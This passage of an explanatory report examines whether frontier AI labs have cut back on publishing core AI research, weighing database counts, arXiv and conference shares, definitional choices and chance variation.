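# Measuring the decline in frontier labs' publication of core AI research

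## Why AI companies published their research, and what would count as a decline

Companies did much of the research behind today's AI models. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) found that Google, OpenAI and Meta developed most of the recent techniques used in large language models, the text-generating systems that power chatbots. Through the 2010s, these companies published such work in papers that anyone, including rivals, could read. Since about 2023, many people in the field have said that the companies publish less of it. The claim is mainly about frontier labs, which are companies or company divisions that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. It concerns core AI research, meaning work on how to build and train capable models, including their architecture, data, optimisation, scaling and reinforcement learning. The term excludes safety studies,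 applications and evaluations.

People make the claim in different forms. In June 2026 The Information (2026) reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity AI, was urging academics to publish more openly because frontier companies were cutting back. The co-chairs of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, wrote that "frontier labs are disclosing less". Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at the same institute, was more careful. He told Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, that big technology companies still publish many AI papers, but that these are less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work. Zhang could be right even if the number of papers never fell.

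If the claim is true in any of these forms, outsiders lose a way to check companies' results. A paper that describes a method lets other researchers repeat the work and find out whether the result holds, and the AI Index co-chairs noted that independent testing "does not always confirm what developers report". Outside evaluators can do part of this checking without a paper. However, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

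Papers also give other people something to build on. Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made this argument to Hemmadi (2024) in *Publish or profit*. The field began work on language models while the big labs still published freely, and open language models stayed fairly close to proprietary ones. Models that also handle images and sound arrived after the labs had started to share less, and the proprietary ones were well ahead. The comparison is only suggestive, because open developers had also had less time to work on the newer models.

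Publication also helps outsiders judge the risks of AI models. In *Study*, a 2023 summary of work by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, Eastwood put industry's share of the largest AI models at 96%. Thompson pointed out that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another model to compare it with, which takes resources that few outsiders have. Regulators and academics therefore rely heavily on what the company chooses to disclose. Even a company that lets people download its model can tell them little about it. Stanford University (2025) described DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of downloadable models, as "quite opaque".

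### Why companies let their researchers publish

*Bread Upon the Waters* (2025), a study of corporate science, describes a persistent conflict of interest between scientists and the firms that employ them. Scientists strongly want to publish, both to advance their careers and to contribute to knowledge, while firms want to limit disclosure so they can keep the returns on research they paid for. Firms allow publication when it benefits them. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 studies and found five such incentives: gaining access to outside knowledge and resources, attracting and keeping researchers, supporting patents and other intellectual property, building a reputation, and helping to sell products.

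Recruitment seems to have been the main reason AI companies published their research. Deep learning, the technique behind current models, developed in universities, where researchers build their careers on papers. When American technology companies hired these researchers in the mid-2010s, they let them keep publishing, and Albergotti describes this promise as part of what attracted them, along with the pay. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI lab, told an audience in London in late 2016 that publishing at the lab was "not just a possibility, it's a requirement". He also said that telling scientists they may not talk about their work would "basically ruin their career", according to Business Insider's report of the remarks.

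Apple used to ban its researchers from publishing, to keep future products secret. According to Fortune (2016), the ban made people wonder whether Apple was at the cutting edge and hurt its ability to hire. Apple ended the ban in December 2016.

OpenAI's founders privately gave a similar reason for openness, and they expected it to apply only for a time. On 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI began, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term", for the sake of recruitment (the website Internal Tech Emails reproduces the message). He added that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup", according to the part of the exchange that OpenAI (2024) published during a legal dispute with him.

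Google published more willingly. Its longtime head of AI, Jeff Dean, ran the department "like a university", and the department published nearly 500 studies from 2019 on, according to a 2023 Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. But Google's incentives could change as well. A company that can attract researchers with pay and computing power alone has less need to let them publish, and it gives up more by publishing once the results are worth a lot of money.

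### The transformer paper

One Google paper shows how large that cost can be. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network design for processing text. The leading designs of the time mostly read a sentence one word after another, so each step of the calculation depended on the one before. A transformer can process all the words of a training sentence at once, which makes training much faster. For each word, it computes how relevant every other word is, then builds a new representation of the word as an average over the sentence, weighted by relevance.

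"Attention Is All You Need", by Vaswani and colleagues, gave nearly enough detail for others to reproduce the work. It included the equations, the number of layers (six in each half of the network) and the formula for the learning rate, which rose for 4,000 steps and then fell. It also described the training data, which for German was about 4.5 million sentence pairs from a standard translation set. Training on one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 chips took 12 hours for the basic model and three and a half days for the large one.

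About a year later, OpenAI used the transformer design for its first GPT model. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* says the model "largely follows the original transformer work". OpenAI kept one half of the design, the decoder, and stacked twelve layers of it. It trained the model to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then tuned it for particular tasks. The model beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks, and its successors powered ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Within months, Google changed its publication policy, partly out of concern that its own papers had helped ChatGPT, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. By 2025, Google DeepMind was holding some papers back for six months before publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release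 of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher who could no longer "imagine us putting out the transformer papers".

Rivals used Google's published techniques more than once. Cottier and colleagues took the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023 and traced their techniques to the papers that introduced them. Techniques from Google, excluding DeepMind, appeared most often, about three times as often as OpenAI's. But the method relies on developers describing their models, so it misses any technique a lab borrows without disclosing it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had already omitted the model's architecture and size.

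### Where a result can appear

AI research reaches the public in several formats, and a count can include one and miss another. Researchers usually start by posting a preprint, a version of the paper made public before or without peer review, most often on the server arXiv. Many then submit the paper to a large yearly conference, such as NeurIPS, where other researchers review the submissions and the organisers publish the ones they accept. Journals, which do this job in most sciences, are slower and matter less in AI, though they do publish some company work. The transformer paper came out as a preprint and as a NeurIPS paper in the same year, so a database has to merge two records to count it once.

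Companies also issue documents without peer review. A model report is any document in which a developer describes a model. It may be a long technical report, a system card (which deals largely with safety tests) or a model card of a few pages. Blog posts are even less formal and often accompany a product launch. The company decides what to include in all of these.

The borders between formats are not sharp. OpenAI put the first GPT paper on its own website, with the label "Preprint. Work in progress." It has the abstract, experiments and references of an academic paper, but anyone who counts only conference proceedings will miss it. A result may not even get that far. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding open problem, in a post on X. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, remarks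 on the choice of a tweet over a preprint; the post had more than 39 million views by 27 July. (This was a result in mathematics that Alpöge found with an AI model, so it is not core AI research, but a lab could announce a training method in the same way.)

### Five meanings of "decline"

A decline could mean that a company publishes fewer papers than it used to, or fewer per researcher. It could also mean that the company publishes a smaller share of the field's papers, though this may happen just because others are publishing more. Or the company could publish as many papers as before but fewer on core methods, or keep releasing documents about its main models but put less technical detail in each.

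Whether a lab's publishing has declined depends on the measure. Suppose a lab's annual output of papers grows by a fifth over four years, while the field's output doubles and the lab's research staff triples. The lab publishes more papers than before, but its share of the field's papers has fallen by 40% and its papers per researcher by 60%.

| Invented lab | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 100 | 120 |
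| Share of the field's papers | 1.0% (of 10,000) | 0.6% (of 20,000) |
| Papers per researcher | 0.5 (200 staff) | 0.2 (600 staff) |
| Papers on core methods | 60 | 30 |
| Training details given in its main model report, out of 20 | 16 | 5 |

The lab's press office could truthfully announce record output while a critic truthfully said that the lab had gone quiet. A fall in the share or in papers per researcher doesn't necessarily mean that the lab is withholding research, since the field may have grown, or the new staff may be engineers whom nobody expects to write papers. The last two rows are closer to what most people who complain about secrecy mean, but they are harder to measure because somebody has to decide which papers are about core methods and which details a report should include.

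Even the simple count needs a rule for attributing papers to organisations. Studies generally treat a paper as a company paper if at least one author lists a company as an affiliation. Many also use full counting, which credits the paper once to every organisation listed, however little it contributed. Aidan Gomez, one of eight authors on the transformer paper, listed the University of Toronto, with a footnote explaining that he did the work at Google Brain. Full counting therefore gives Toronto the same credit as Google. Counts also don't measure a paper's importance. If Google had withheld only the transformer paper, its 2017 total would have been lower by one.

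Real data can show a similar split to the one in the invented table. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share of papers with an industry author fell after a peak between 2018 and 2021, while the documentation in industry papers, such as shared code and data, improved relative to academic papers. One possible reason given in the study is that the work companies still send to conferences is essentially academic or no longer gives them an edge. Meanwhile, according to Stanford HAI, frontier labs have stopped reporting how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) their models have. So a company can publish less detail per document in its model reports but not in its conference papers.

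### Four explanations

Suppose that one of these measures does fall. Four explanations come up again and again.

Pre-publication review has tightened if a company's researchers find it harder, or have to wait longer, to get the approvals they need to submit or post a paper.

Strategic secrecy means a company withholds results because rivals could use them. Anthropic is fairly open about doing this. Albergotti reported that the company said in 2024 that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons.

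Product focus means that companies have moved staff and effort from open-ended research to products, so they produce fewer publishable results. Publication can fall this way even if companies withhold nothing. "We're shipping product, and we're focused on that," Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, told Hemmadi.

In a format shift, labs still release their results, but as blog posts, model reports or code, which a count of papers does not include.

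More than one of these four explanations can be right. A company that wants to keep results from its rivals, for example, will probably use its review process to do it. Google's 2023 policy, as Fox Business describes it, let researchers release papers only after the company had a chance to put the findings into products. That review rule had a competitive purpose, and Google was also speeding up its product launches at the time. Secrecy can also reduce what a paper reveals without reducing the number of papers published. The software firm ServiceNow told Hemmadi that it is less likely to publish on technology it is currently building into products, and that when it does publish, it replaces its proprietary datasets with public ones.

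Companies also withhold results for reasons other than competition. In a 2016 email, Sutskever gave a safety reason for becoming less open. He argued that if safe AI turns out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. A lab may also withhold a finding for security reasons, for instance because attackers could use it to disable a model's safeguards. Fox Business adds that details about training data could expose a company to copyright claims. An outsider who sees only that a paper is missing cannot tell which of these motives applies, and a company may have several at once. Hemmadi notes that Cohere, for example, holds back proprietary training data and some improvements to its models for both business and safety reasons.

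## Counts of company papers in bibliographic databases

The most direct way to test whether a company is publishing less is to count its papers each year. Researchers usually do this with a bibliographic database, which records each paper's title, date, authors, and the authors' listed institutions. They have to choose a database, match papers to companies, decide which papers are about AI, assign credit for each paper, and allow for papers that reach the database late. A mistake at any of these steps can create a false decline or hide a real one.

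### How researchers make a count

Many counts start from OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works from all fields. Cottier and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Epoch AI, used it for their 2023 comparison of AI companies. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University merges several databases into a collection of more than 280 million articles, according to ETO's *Documentation* for its company dataset. Other researchers count only preprints on arXiv.

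The next step is to match papers to companies. OpenAlex lists "Microsoft (United States)" and "Microsoft Research (United Kingdom)" as separate institutions, and it sometimes assigns a paper to the wrong branch. For instance, it listed one well-known paper by a Facebook AI researcher under "Meta (Israel)". Cottier and colleagues therefore merged all the entries for each company. They also renamed the Chinese company SenseTime, which OpenAlex had recorded as "Group Sense".

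OpenAI's records needed the most correction. Cottier and colleagues got 236 results when they searched for OpenAI's name in the affiliations that authors had typed, but OpenAlex had linked only 81 works to the company. It had not linked OpenAI to the 2020 paper on GPT-3, one of the language models that led to ChatGPT. It had also wrongly credited OpenAI with a 2017 reprint of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition paper, because one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, had since moved there. Cottier and colleagues removed the reprint, then searched OpenAlex for the titles listed on OpenAI's research page and added 82 works by hand, which brought the total to 163.

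That correction doubled OpenAI's apparent output. It also cut the company's citations per author from 163 to 96 a year, because it counted many more authors as OpenAI staff. An analyst who corrected the records for only some years could make OpenAI's output appear to double or halve even if it had stayed the same.

Researchers then have to decide which papers are about AI. Cottier and colleagues kept every paper that OpenAlex labelled "Artificial Intelligence" or "Machine Learning". To see what this missed, they looked for 128 company papers that had introduced well-known AI models and found 125 of them in their dataset. ETO uses machine learning models to sort papers, and some researchers search titles and abstracts for keywords.

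None of these methods separates core AI research from other AI research. A paper that applies a standard model to X-rays counts as much as one that introduces a better way to train models. Such applications are a large part of the literature. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that about a tenth of all English-language AI articles from 2019 to 2024 have a medical use.

Epoch AI and ETO both use full counting, so a joint paper counts once for each organisation. This matters little for comparisons between companies, since only 3.6% of the papers in Epoch AI's data involved more than one of the companies it selected. It matters more for papers that companies write with universities, which are far more common. If a company closed a lab but kept its name on joint papers with professors, its full count would fall by less than its research did.

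Researchers also have to remove duplicates, such as the preprint and conference versions of one paper. Duplicates made up 14% of the works on Cottier and colleagues' initial list.

### The gap after 2021

The last step is to allow for late or missing records, which are the most likely cause of a false decline in a count. OpenAlex had drawn on Microsoft Academic Graph, a database to which Microsoft stopped adding entries in May 2021. Cottier and colleagues noticed that OpenAlex held fewer publications for 2022 and, to a lesser extent, 2021, and traced the shortfall to the loss of this source.

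A plot of company papers by year from this data would have shown a fall that began in 2021 and got steeper in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Readers could easily have mistaken this for growing secrecy. Plotting university papers from the same database can catch such an error. If they fall at the same time, the database is the likely cause.

Cottier and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing companies over the whole period from January 2010 to 1 June 2023, and by checking that their main conclusions also held for earlier years. The missing records lowered every company's total but had little effect on the ranking. The study is therefore useful for comparing companies, but it can't show whether any of them started to publish less in 2022 or 2023.

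ETO's data have a similar weakness. ETO warns that its sources sometimes lag by months or even years, which particularly affects companies that are new or have recently become more active. Several frontier labs fit that description. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was too young for Epoch AI to include in its publication measures.

### Total output and influence

To choose which companies to compare, Cottier and colleagues scored each one on its share of the most cited AI papers and on the number of notable AI models it had built. They kept the top 25, then dropped two that had qualified because of a single outlier. The remaining 23 had 66,175 papers between them. Microsoft had the most, with 14,550. Google had 10,094, not counting DeepMind, which they treated as a separate company because it had long operated independently. Huawei ranked fourth and Tencent sixth, and OpenAI came last even after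 the correction.

Ranking the companies by citations per paper nearly reverses the order. OpenAI's papers averaged 125 citations, DeepMind's 91, Meta's 56, Google's 43 and Microsoft's 23, counting only citations from the year of publication and the next three years.

In the same study, Cottier and colleagues measured influence more directly by tracing techniques used in the ten largest documented language models. They identified 26 techniques that companies had introduced and at least one of the ten models used, including the transformer, instruction tuning (training a model on examples of people's requests and good responses) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model towards answers that people prefer). Google introduced 14 of the techniques, with 55 adoptions across the ten models. OpenAI introduced five, with 19 adoptions, and Meta three, with 13.

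A paper count would hardly change if this work went unpublished. If Google had withheld every paper behind its 14 techniques, its total of 10,094 would have fallen by less than 0.2%. OpenAI's would have fallen by about 3%, which is also too little to notice.

The adoption figures are rough, as Cottier and colleagues acknowledge. Several techniques have disputed origins, and the choice of which to include affects the companies' ranking. Meta would move ahead of OpenAI if the list left out the use of examples in a prompt to show a model what to do. The study also excluded GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 because their developers had published too little about how they built them. A repeat of the study on today's leading models would have to exclude many more.

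Different databases also give quite different totals for the same company. ETO published its company figures in its *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* (PARAT), which covered the papers, patents and staff of 691 companies at the end of 2024. ETO also runs the Research Almanac, a broader guide to research trends that began in May 2023 and lists the companies with the most papers.

| AI papers | Epoch AI, 2010 to June 2023 | PARAT, ten years, as of December 2024 | Research Almanac, 2019 to 2024 |
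|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 10,706 | 4,641 |
| Google | 10,094 (and 755 for DeepMind) | 11,213 (all of Alphabet) | 4,575 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 3,032 | 1,746 |

The different periods can't easily explain the whole gap between the last two columns. Google's and Meta's AI output was growing quickly, so the six years from 2019 should contain most of a ten-year total. Yet ETO lists fewer than half as many papers for Google and Microsoft in the Almanac as it did in PARAT. ETO improved its affiliation data between the two releases, which may account for some of the difference. ETO also warns in its *Documentation* for the Almanac that papers with no recorded affiliation may be missing from the organisation tables. Someone who compared an old PARAT figure with a new Almanac figure could easily report a collapse in company publishing by mistake.

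### Growth rates for single companies

A ten-year total can't show a recent change, so PARAT also gave each company a growth rate, which ETO defined as the average annual percentage increase over the last three years with complete data. ETO's *Alphabet (including Google)* page lists 9,420 AI papers for 2013 to 2023 and growth of 20.8% a year between 2018 and 2021. For Meta, ETO reported growth over the same years of 26% a year in papers on computer vision, 36% in those on language and 72% in those on robotics.

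ETO's *OpenAI* page lists 166 AI papers for 2015 to 2025 and a decline of 11% a year between 2020 and 2023.

The growth rates for Alphabet and OpenAI cover different periods, so they don't establish that Google kept publishing while OpenAI cut back. Alphabet's ends in 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out and more than a year before Google tightened its publication policy, so it isn't evidence for or against a decline that people date to 2023. OpenAI's covers at least the first of the relevant years.

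The breakdown by subject makes OpenAI's decline harder to attribute to secrecy about language models. According to ETO, OpenAI's robotics papers fell by 50% a year from 2020 to 2023, while its language papers grew by 35% a year, its vision papers by 27% and its AI safety papers by 75%. Its papers on large language models grew by about 3% a year. On these figures, OpenAI seems to have published less mainly because it was doing less robotics. But one or two papers can move these growth rates by tens of percentage points, because PARAT lists only 18 robotics papers and 27 language papers from OpenAI between 2015 and 2025.

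ETO's total of 166 OpenAI papers may also be wrong. Cottier and colleagues had already found 163 by June 2023, and ETO's count covers a period that runs more than two years longer. OpenAI may have published very little after mid-2023, but it is at least as likely that ETO's data miss some of the papers that OpenAlex missed before the hand correction. The two projects also classify AI papers differently.

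### How much a small count can vary by chance

OpenAI averaged only about 15 papers a year in ETO's data, so its annual count would vary a lot even in a perfect database. A project may slip from December to January, or three papers may happen to finish together.

Suppose a lab publishes 20 papers in one year and its output then falls by 11% a year for three years. It ends up publishing 20 × 0.89³, or about 14 papers a year, which is six fewer. Whether six is a lot depends on how much the count would vary anyway. If papers appear independently at a steady average rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. The variance of the difference between two years is the sum of their variances, here 20 + 14 = 34. The standard deviation, the usual measure of variation, is the square root of that, about 5.8.

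The fall of six is about the size of ordinary variation. If papers appeared independently, a lab with a steady average of 17 a year would still show a drop of six or more between two given years about one time in six. Labs often release several papers from one project together, which makes chance variation larger still.

The same percentage decline would be unmistakable at Google. Alphabet's 9,420 papers over 11 years average about 860 a year. A fall of 11% a year for three years would reduce that to roughly 600, a loss of more than 250 papers against a standard deviation of about 38. A good yearly count could therefore detect a moderate decline at Google or Microsoft, but only a very large one at OpenAI.

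ETO's definition suggests that it takes a simple average of the three yearly changes, in which case −11% fits many different histories. For example, changes of −50%, +50% and −33% also average −11%, and they would take a lab from 20 papers to 10, then 15, then 10. The steady fall from 20 to 14 is the mildest decline that fits the figure, so OpenAI's output may have dropped by considerably more than the headline rate suggests. Even a fall from 20 to 10, though, would be less than two standard deviations.

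Yearly counts would settle some of this. ETO's downloadable dataset lists them for each company and marks years in which the data are still incomplete. But ETO last updated the dataset on 14 October 2025, and on 11 May 2026 it archived the data and closed PARAT. Researchers can still use the archived figures to study the first years after ChatGPT, but ETO will not add any more. The Research Almanac gives only a single total for each company for 2019 to 2024 instead of yearly counts.

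The writer Dror Poleg's more recent ranking, *Companies Publishing the Most AI Research*, uses OpenAlex data up to 2025 to compare each company's papers in 2021–2025 with those in 2016–2020. Alphabet and Microsoft are at the top, and several Chinese companies are catching up quickly. But five-year blocks are too long to test for a recent decline. A company that published 100 papers a year until 2020, 200 a year in 2021 and 2022, and 100 a year after that would show 40% growth between the blocks, even though its output halved in 2023. The later block also includes the years in which OpenAlex lost one of its main sources.

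Two well-known yearly surveys don't supply the missing counts of company papers. One is the *State of AI Report*, published by Nathan Benaich and the investment firm Air Street Capital. The online summaries of Benaich's *State of AI Report 2025* (2025) and *State of AI Report 2026* (2026) don't include a count of papers by company. The other survey, from Stanford HAI, reports that AI publications as a whole continued to grow, but publications from any particular lab could still have risen or fallen.

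### Preprints about language models

arXiv offers fresher data, since papers appear there within days of submission. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) covers 16,979 arXiv papers from January 2018 to early September 2023 whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "language model", "BERT" or "GPT-4". It compares each institution's share of the papers before 2023 with its share in 2023.

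Movva and colleagues examined 321 institutions and found that the four whose share of papers fell most were all big technology companies. Google's share dropped from 6.7% to 3.8%, Microsoft's from 6.8% to 5.4%, Amazon's from 3.0% to 1.9% and Meta's from 2.9% to 1.9%. Their combined share fell from 19.3% to 13.0%. Movva and colleagues suggested that the companies might have given basic research a lower priority or become more secretive because of competition. They concluded that top companies were publishing less overall, in addition to the well-known cases of leaving details out of model reports.

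Their shares don't establish this, because the number of papers about language models was rising very fast. They counted 2,746 first authors in 2023 who had never written a paper on language processing before, about half of that year's first authors. That implies at least 5,500 papers in the first eight months of 2023, and so at most about 11,500 in the previous five years. Google's share fell from 6.7% of the earlier papers to 3.8% of the 2023 papers, but that works out to an increase from at most about 13 papers a month to at least 25.

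So Google was publishing papers on language models at about twice its average rate for 2018 to 2022, while its share fell by more than two-fifths. It may still have slowed down compared with 2022, when its output was probably well above that average, but the study can't show whether it did because it pools the earlier years. The study also stops in September 2023, only a few months after Google changed its policy, when papers finished under the old rules would still have been coming out.

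### Preprints with no known affiliation

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) compiled the longest recent series, which covers companies as a group. They collected papers from arXiv's artificial intelligence category for 2021 to 2025 and took the authors' affiliations from OpenAlex or, failing that, from the web version of the paper. The language model GPT-4o-mini then classified each paper as academic only, company only, mixed or unknown. If it found no institution, it tried again with the authors' email addresses, where an ending such as ".edu" indicates a university and ".com" a company. This procedure classified 93 of 100 test papers correctly.

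| Year | All papers | Company only | Mixed | Unknown | Share with a known company author | Same share after adjustment for unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,520 | 729 | 2,528 | 4,021 | 26% | 36% |
| 2022 | 14,805 | 822 | 3,186 | 4,438 | 27% | 35% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 1,219 | 4,623 | 6,221 | 27% | 32% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 1,902 | 6,412 | 9,720 | 25% | 35% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 2,594 | 7,441 | 16,462 | 22% | 36% |

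(The two columns of shares add company-only and mixed papers from Maganur and Kejriwal's counts.)

Papers by companies alone more than tripled between 2021 and 2025 and were about 6% of the total in both years, so they show no sign of a general retreat from publishing. When papers with both company and outside authors are included, the company share fell from 26% to 22%, which at face value is a modest relative decline.

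The figure is unreliable because some of the unknown papers, which grew from 32% of the total in 2021 to 37% in 2025, certainly had company authors. Depending on whether none or all of them did, companies took part in 26% to 58% of papers in 2021 and 22% to 59% in 2025. The data are therefore consistent with either a large fall or a large rise in company participation.

Maganur and Kejriwal picked 50 unknown papers from each year at random and checked them by hand. In the 2021 sample, 15 of the 50 had a company author, and in the 2025 sample, 19 did. They then applied each year's proportion to all of that year's unknown papers. This adjustment removes the apparent decline, because the share of papers with a company author becomes about 36% in both years.

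A sample of only 50 leaves a margin of error for 2025 of about 13 percentage points on the unknown papers, or about five points on the overall share. The estimates therefore would not detect a true rise or fall of three or four points since 2021. Finer comparisons are even less reliable. Maganur and Kejriwal report that company-only papers rose by 105% between 2023 and 2024 after adjustment, compared with 56% before it. Most of the difference comes from the hand check, which found three company-only papers among the 50 for 2023 and seven among the 50 for 2024.

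Late records distort the end of this series too. In most months, between 15% and 25% of the papers were mixed. In December 2025, only 12 of more than 3,000 were, because Maganur and Kejriwal collected the data before that month's records were complete. They excluded the month when interpreting collaboration trends but included it in the 2025 totals, which adds to the apparent fall in company participation that year.

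A larger sample and a later download could fix both problems, but the series still would not measure frontier labs specifically, because Maganur and Kejriwal count all companies together. If enough start-ups began posting papers, the total would rise even if Google and OpenAI had stopped. The series also misses papers that authors list only under machine learning or computational linguistics, the arXiv categories where many papers about training language models appear.

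## Company shares of conference papers and of the most cited papers

Conference programmes avoid one of the main weaknesses of the arXiv data, the many papers with no known affiliation, because each big AI conference publishes a full list of accepted papers and most of those papers name the authors' employers. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR focus on machine learning and publish much of the field's core AI research. AAAI and IJCAI cover AI more broadly.

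A count of a company's conference papers includes only work that its staff wrote and submitted, the company was willing to release, and outside researchers judged good enough to accept. Reviewers turn down most submissions; ICML accepted 434 of 1,676 in 2017, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2017 Venue Overview*. If a company's count falls, the company may have submitted fewer papers, or reviewers may have rejected more of them.

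Färber and Tampakis (2023) object in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* that a few selected conferences don't represent the field, because they leave out journals and smaller conferences. That is a good reason not to use selected conferences to measure AI research as a whole, but it matters less for frontier labs' core research, which rarely goes to journals.

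### The company share from 2014 to 2024

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, by Kevin Coakley, Thijs Snelleman, Holger Hoos and Odd Erik Gundersen, has the longest detailed series. They collected 56,800 papers from the main tracks of the five conferences and gave each paper's text to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, with a list of questions, including whether any author worked for a company. The model had to quote the passage that supported each answer.

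They then labelled 160 randomly chosen papers by hand. The error rates they report imply that 68 of these papers had a company author, and that the model found 66 of the 68 and wrongly added five others. This is accurate enough to follow a trend, unless the error rates changed over the years. Based on the hand labels, about 42% of papers over the whole period had a company author, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. In an older set of 400 AAAI and IJCAI papers from 2013 to 2016, only 69 (17%) had one.

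Coakley and colleagues plot the company share for each year but don't give the percentages in their text. They call the fall since the 2018–2021 peak a "notable decline". They also write that the number of company papers has declined, which doesn't follow from a falling share.

The number of company papers is the company share multiplied by the total number of papers. The total at the five conferences grew tenfold, from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. Much of that growth came after the peak, with the total rising 82% from 6,616 in 2021. Companies would therefore have published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2021 only if their share had fallen by more than 45% of its 2021 level (1 − 6,616/12,026).

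Suppose companies took part in 45% of the papers in 2021. Their share would have had to drop below 25% by 2024 before their number of papers fell at all. If it dropped to 35%, which would look like a steep decline on a chart, their papers would have increased from 2,977 to 4,209, a rise of 41%. If the peak came in 2018, when the total was only 3,620, the share would have had to fall by 70%. (The chart leaves out purely theoretical papers, but these are only 8% of the total and barely affect the sums.)

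So companies very probably had more papers at these conferences in 2024 than when their share peaked. Coakley and colleagues indicate that company participation was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. If so, the number of company papers rose at least tenfold over the decade.

The company share could have fallen simply because other researchers published more. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025), in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, found that China had become the largest contributor to NeurIPS and that its contribution was growing faster than any other region's. Companies wrote 8% of China's AI papers in 2023 and 16% of America's, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). As Chinese universities get more papers accepted, the company share falls.

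A drop in joint papers is another possible cause. A paper needs only one company author to count as a company paper, so a university group's paper can count because a doctoral student spent a summer at Google and listed both affiliations. If companies took fewer interns or worked less with professors, the company share would fall even if their own researchers published as much as before.

Stanford HAI's figures for all AI publications, not just conference papers, are not enough to establish the opposite trend, a rise in the company share. Its 2025 report attributed 7.1% of 2023 publications to companies, and its 2026 report attributed 11.5% of 2024 publications to them. Over the same year, the reported government share rose from 4.9% to 12.4%, and the academic share fell from 85% to 68%. Changes that large within a year suggest that the data changed more than the research did. Stanford HAI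 excludes papers with unknown affiliations from these shares, and it noted a spike in authors with no known country, which it attributed to changes in the records.

### Why earlier counts disagree

Before Coakley and colleagues, several people had counted company papers at individual conferences, with results that seem impossible to reconcile. Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos (2021) list three of these counts in *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision*. In the first, 20–25% of ICML papers in 2017 had company authors, and in another, 45% did in 2018. A third gave a figure of 22.2% for ICML and NeurIPS in 2019. Taken at face value, these figures mean that company participation roughly doubled in one year and halved in the next.

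Most of the apparent collapse in 2019 comes from a difference in definition. Synced's *ICML 2019 Google ETH Zurich MPI-IS Cambridge PROWLER.io Share Best Paper Honours* (2019) reproduces a Reddit user's statistics on that year's 774 ICML papers. These statistics support three quite different estimates of how much of the conference came from companies.

| Rule for ICML 2019 | Company share |
|---|---|
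| All authors work for companies | 7.8% (60 papers) |
| Each paper's credit divided among its authors' institutions | 23% |
| At least one author works for a company | 41.6% (322 papers) |

The second rule counts only part of each joint paper toward the company total. If each paper carries one unit of credit, companies received 178 units, with 60 from their own papers and 118 from the 262 papers they wrote with universities, or about 0.45 per joint paper.

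Kotseruba and colleagues describe the 22.2% as the share of papers with some industry presence, and cite the same Reddit statistics as confirmation. But in those statistics, that share is 41.6%. The 22.2% is almost certainly a share of divided credit, so the 45% in 2018 should be compared with about 42% in 2019, which is a small dip at most.

The jump between 2017 and 2018 is harder to explain. Some of it may be real, since the same summaries show the share of papers from Google's DeepMind rising from 6% to 13%. But different people made the two counts, and Kotseruba and colleagues warn that all these early studies used noisy data. In their own count, they applied the same rule to all 14,686 papers from five computer vision conferences. The share with a company author rose from under 20% in 2010 to over 40% in 2019. Nearly all the increase came from papers written with universities, which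 rose from 15% to 37% of the total, while papers by companies alone stayed between 2% and 6%.

Researchers also differ on what counts as a company. Kotseruba and colleagues treated nonprofit organisations as academic, but counted research institutes that companies fund and run as industry. Read strictly, this rule would class OpenAI's papers as academic until 2019, when it stopped being purely a nonprofit. Färber and Tampakis used the labels in a database of research organisations, and compared only the organisations labelled "company" and "education". They report that Hagendorff and Meding, who studied about 10,000 papers from 2015 to 2019, searched the full text for a list of academic and industrial words. That method could classify a paper as written by Google's staff because it thanks Google for a grant.

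All of these definitions group frontier labs with every other company, as Maganur and Kejriwal's arXiv series does. In computer vision, the number of companies publishing at the top conferences grew from 20 in 2010 to more than 200 in 2019. Because the count includes so many companies, frontier labs may not have caused the fall in the share after 2021.

### What the remaining company papers disclose

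Coakley and colleagues also examined how well papers document their experiments. They asked the model whether each paper included seven things that help other researchers repeat the work:

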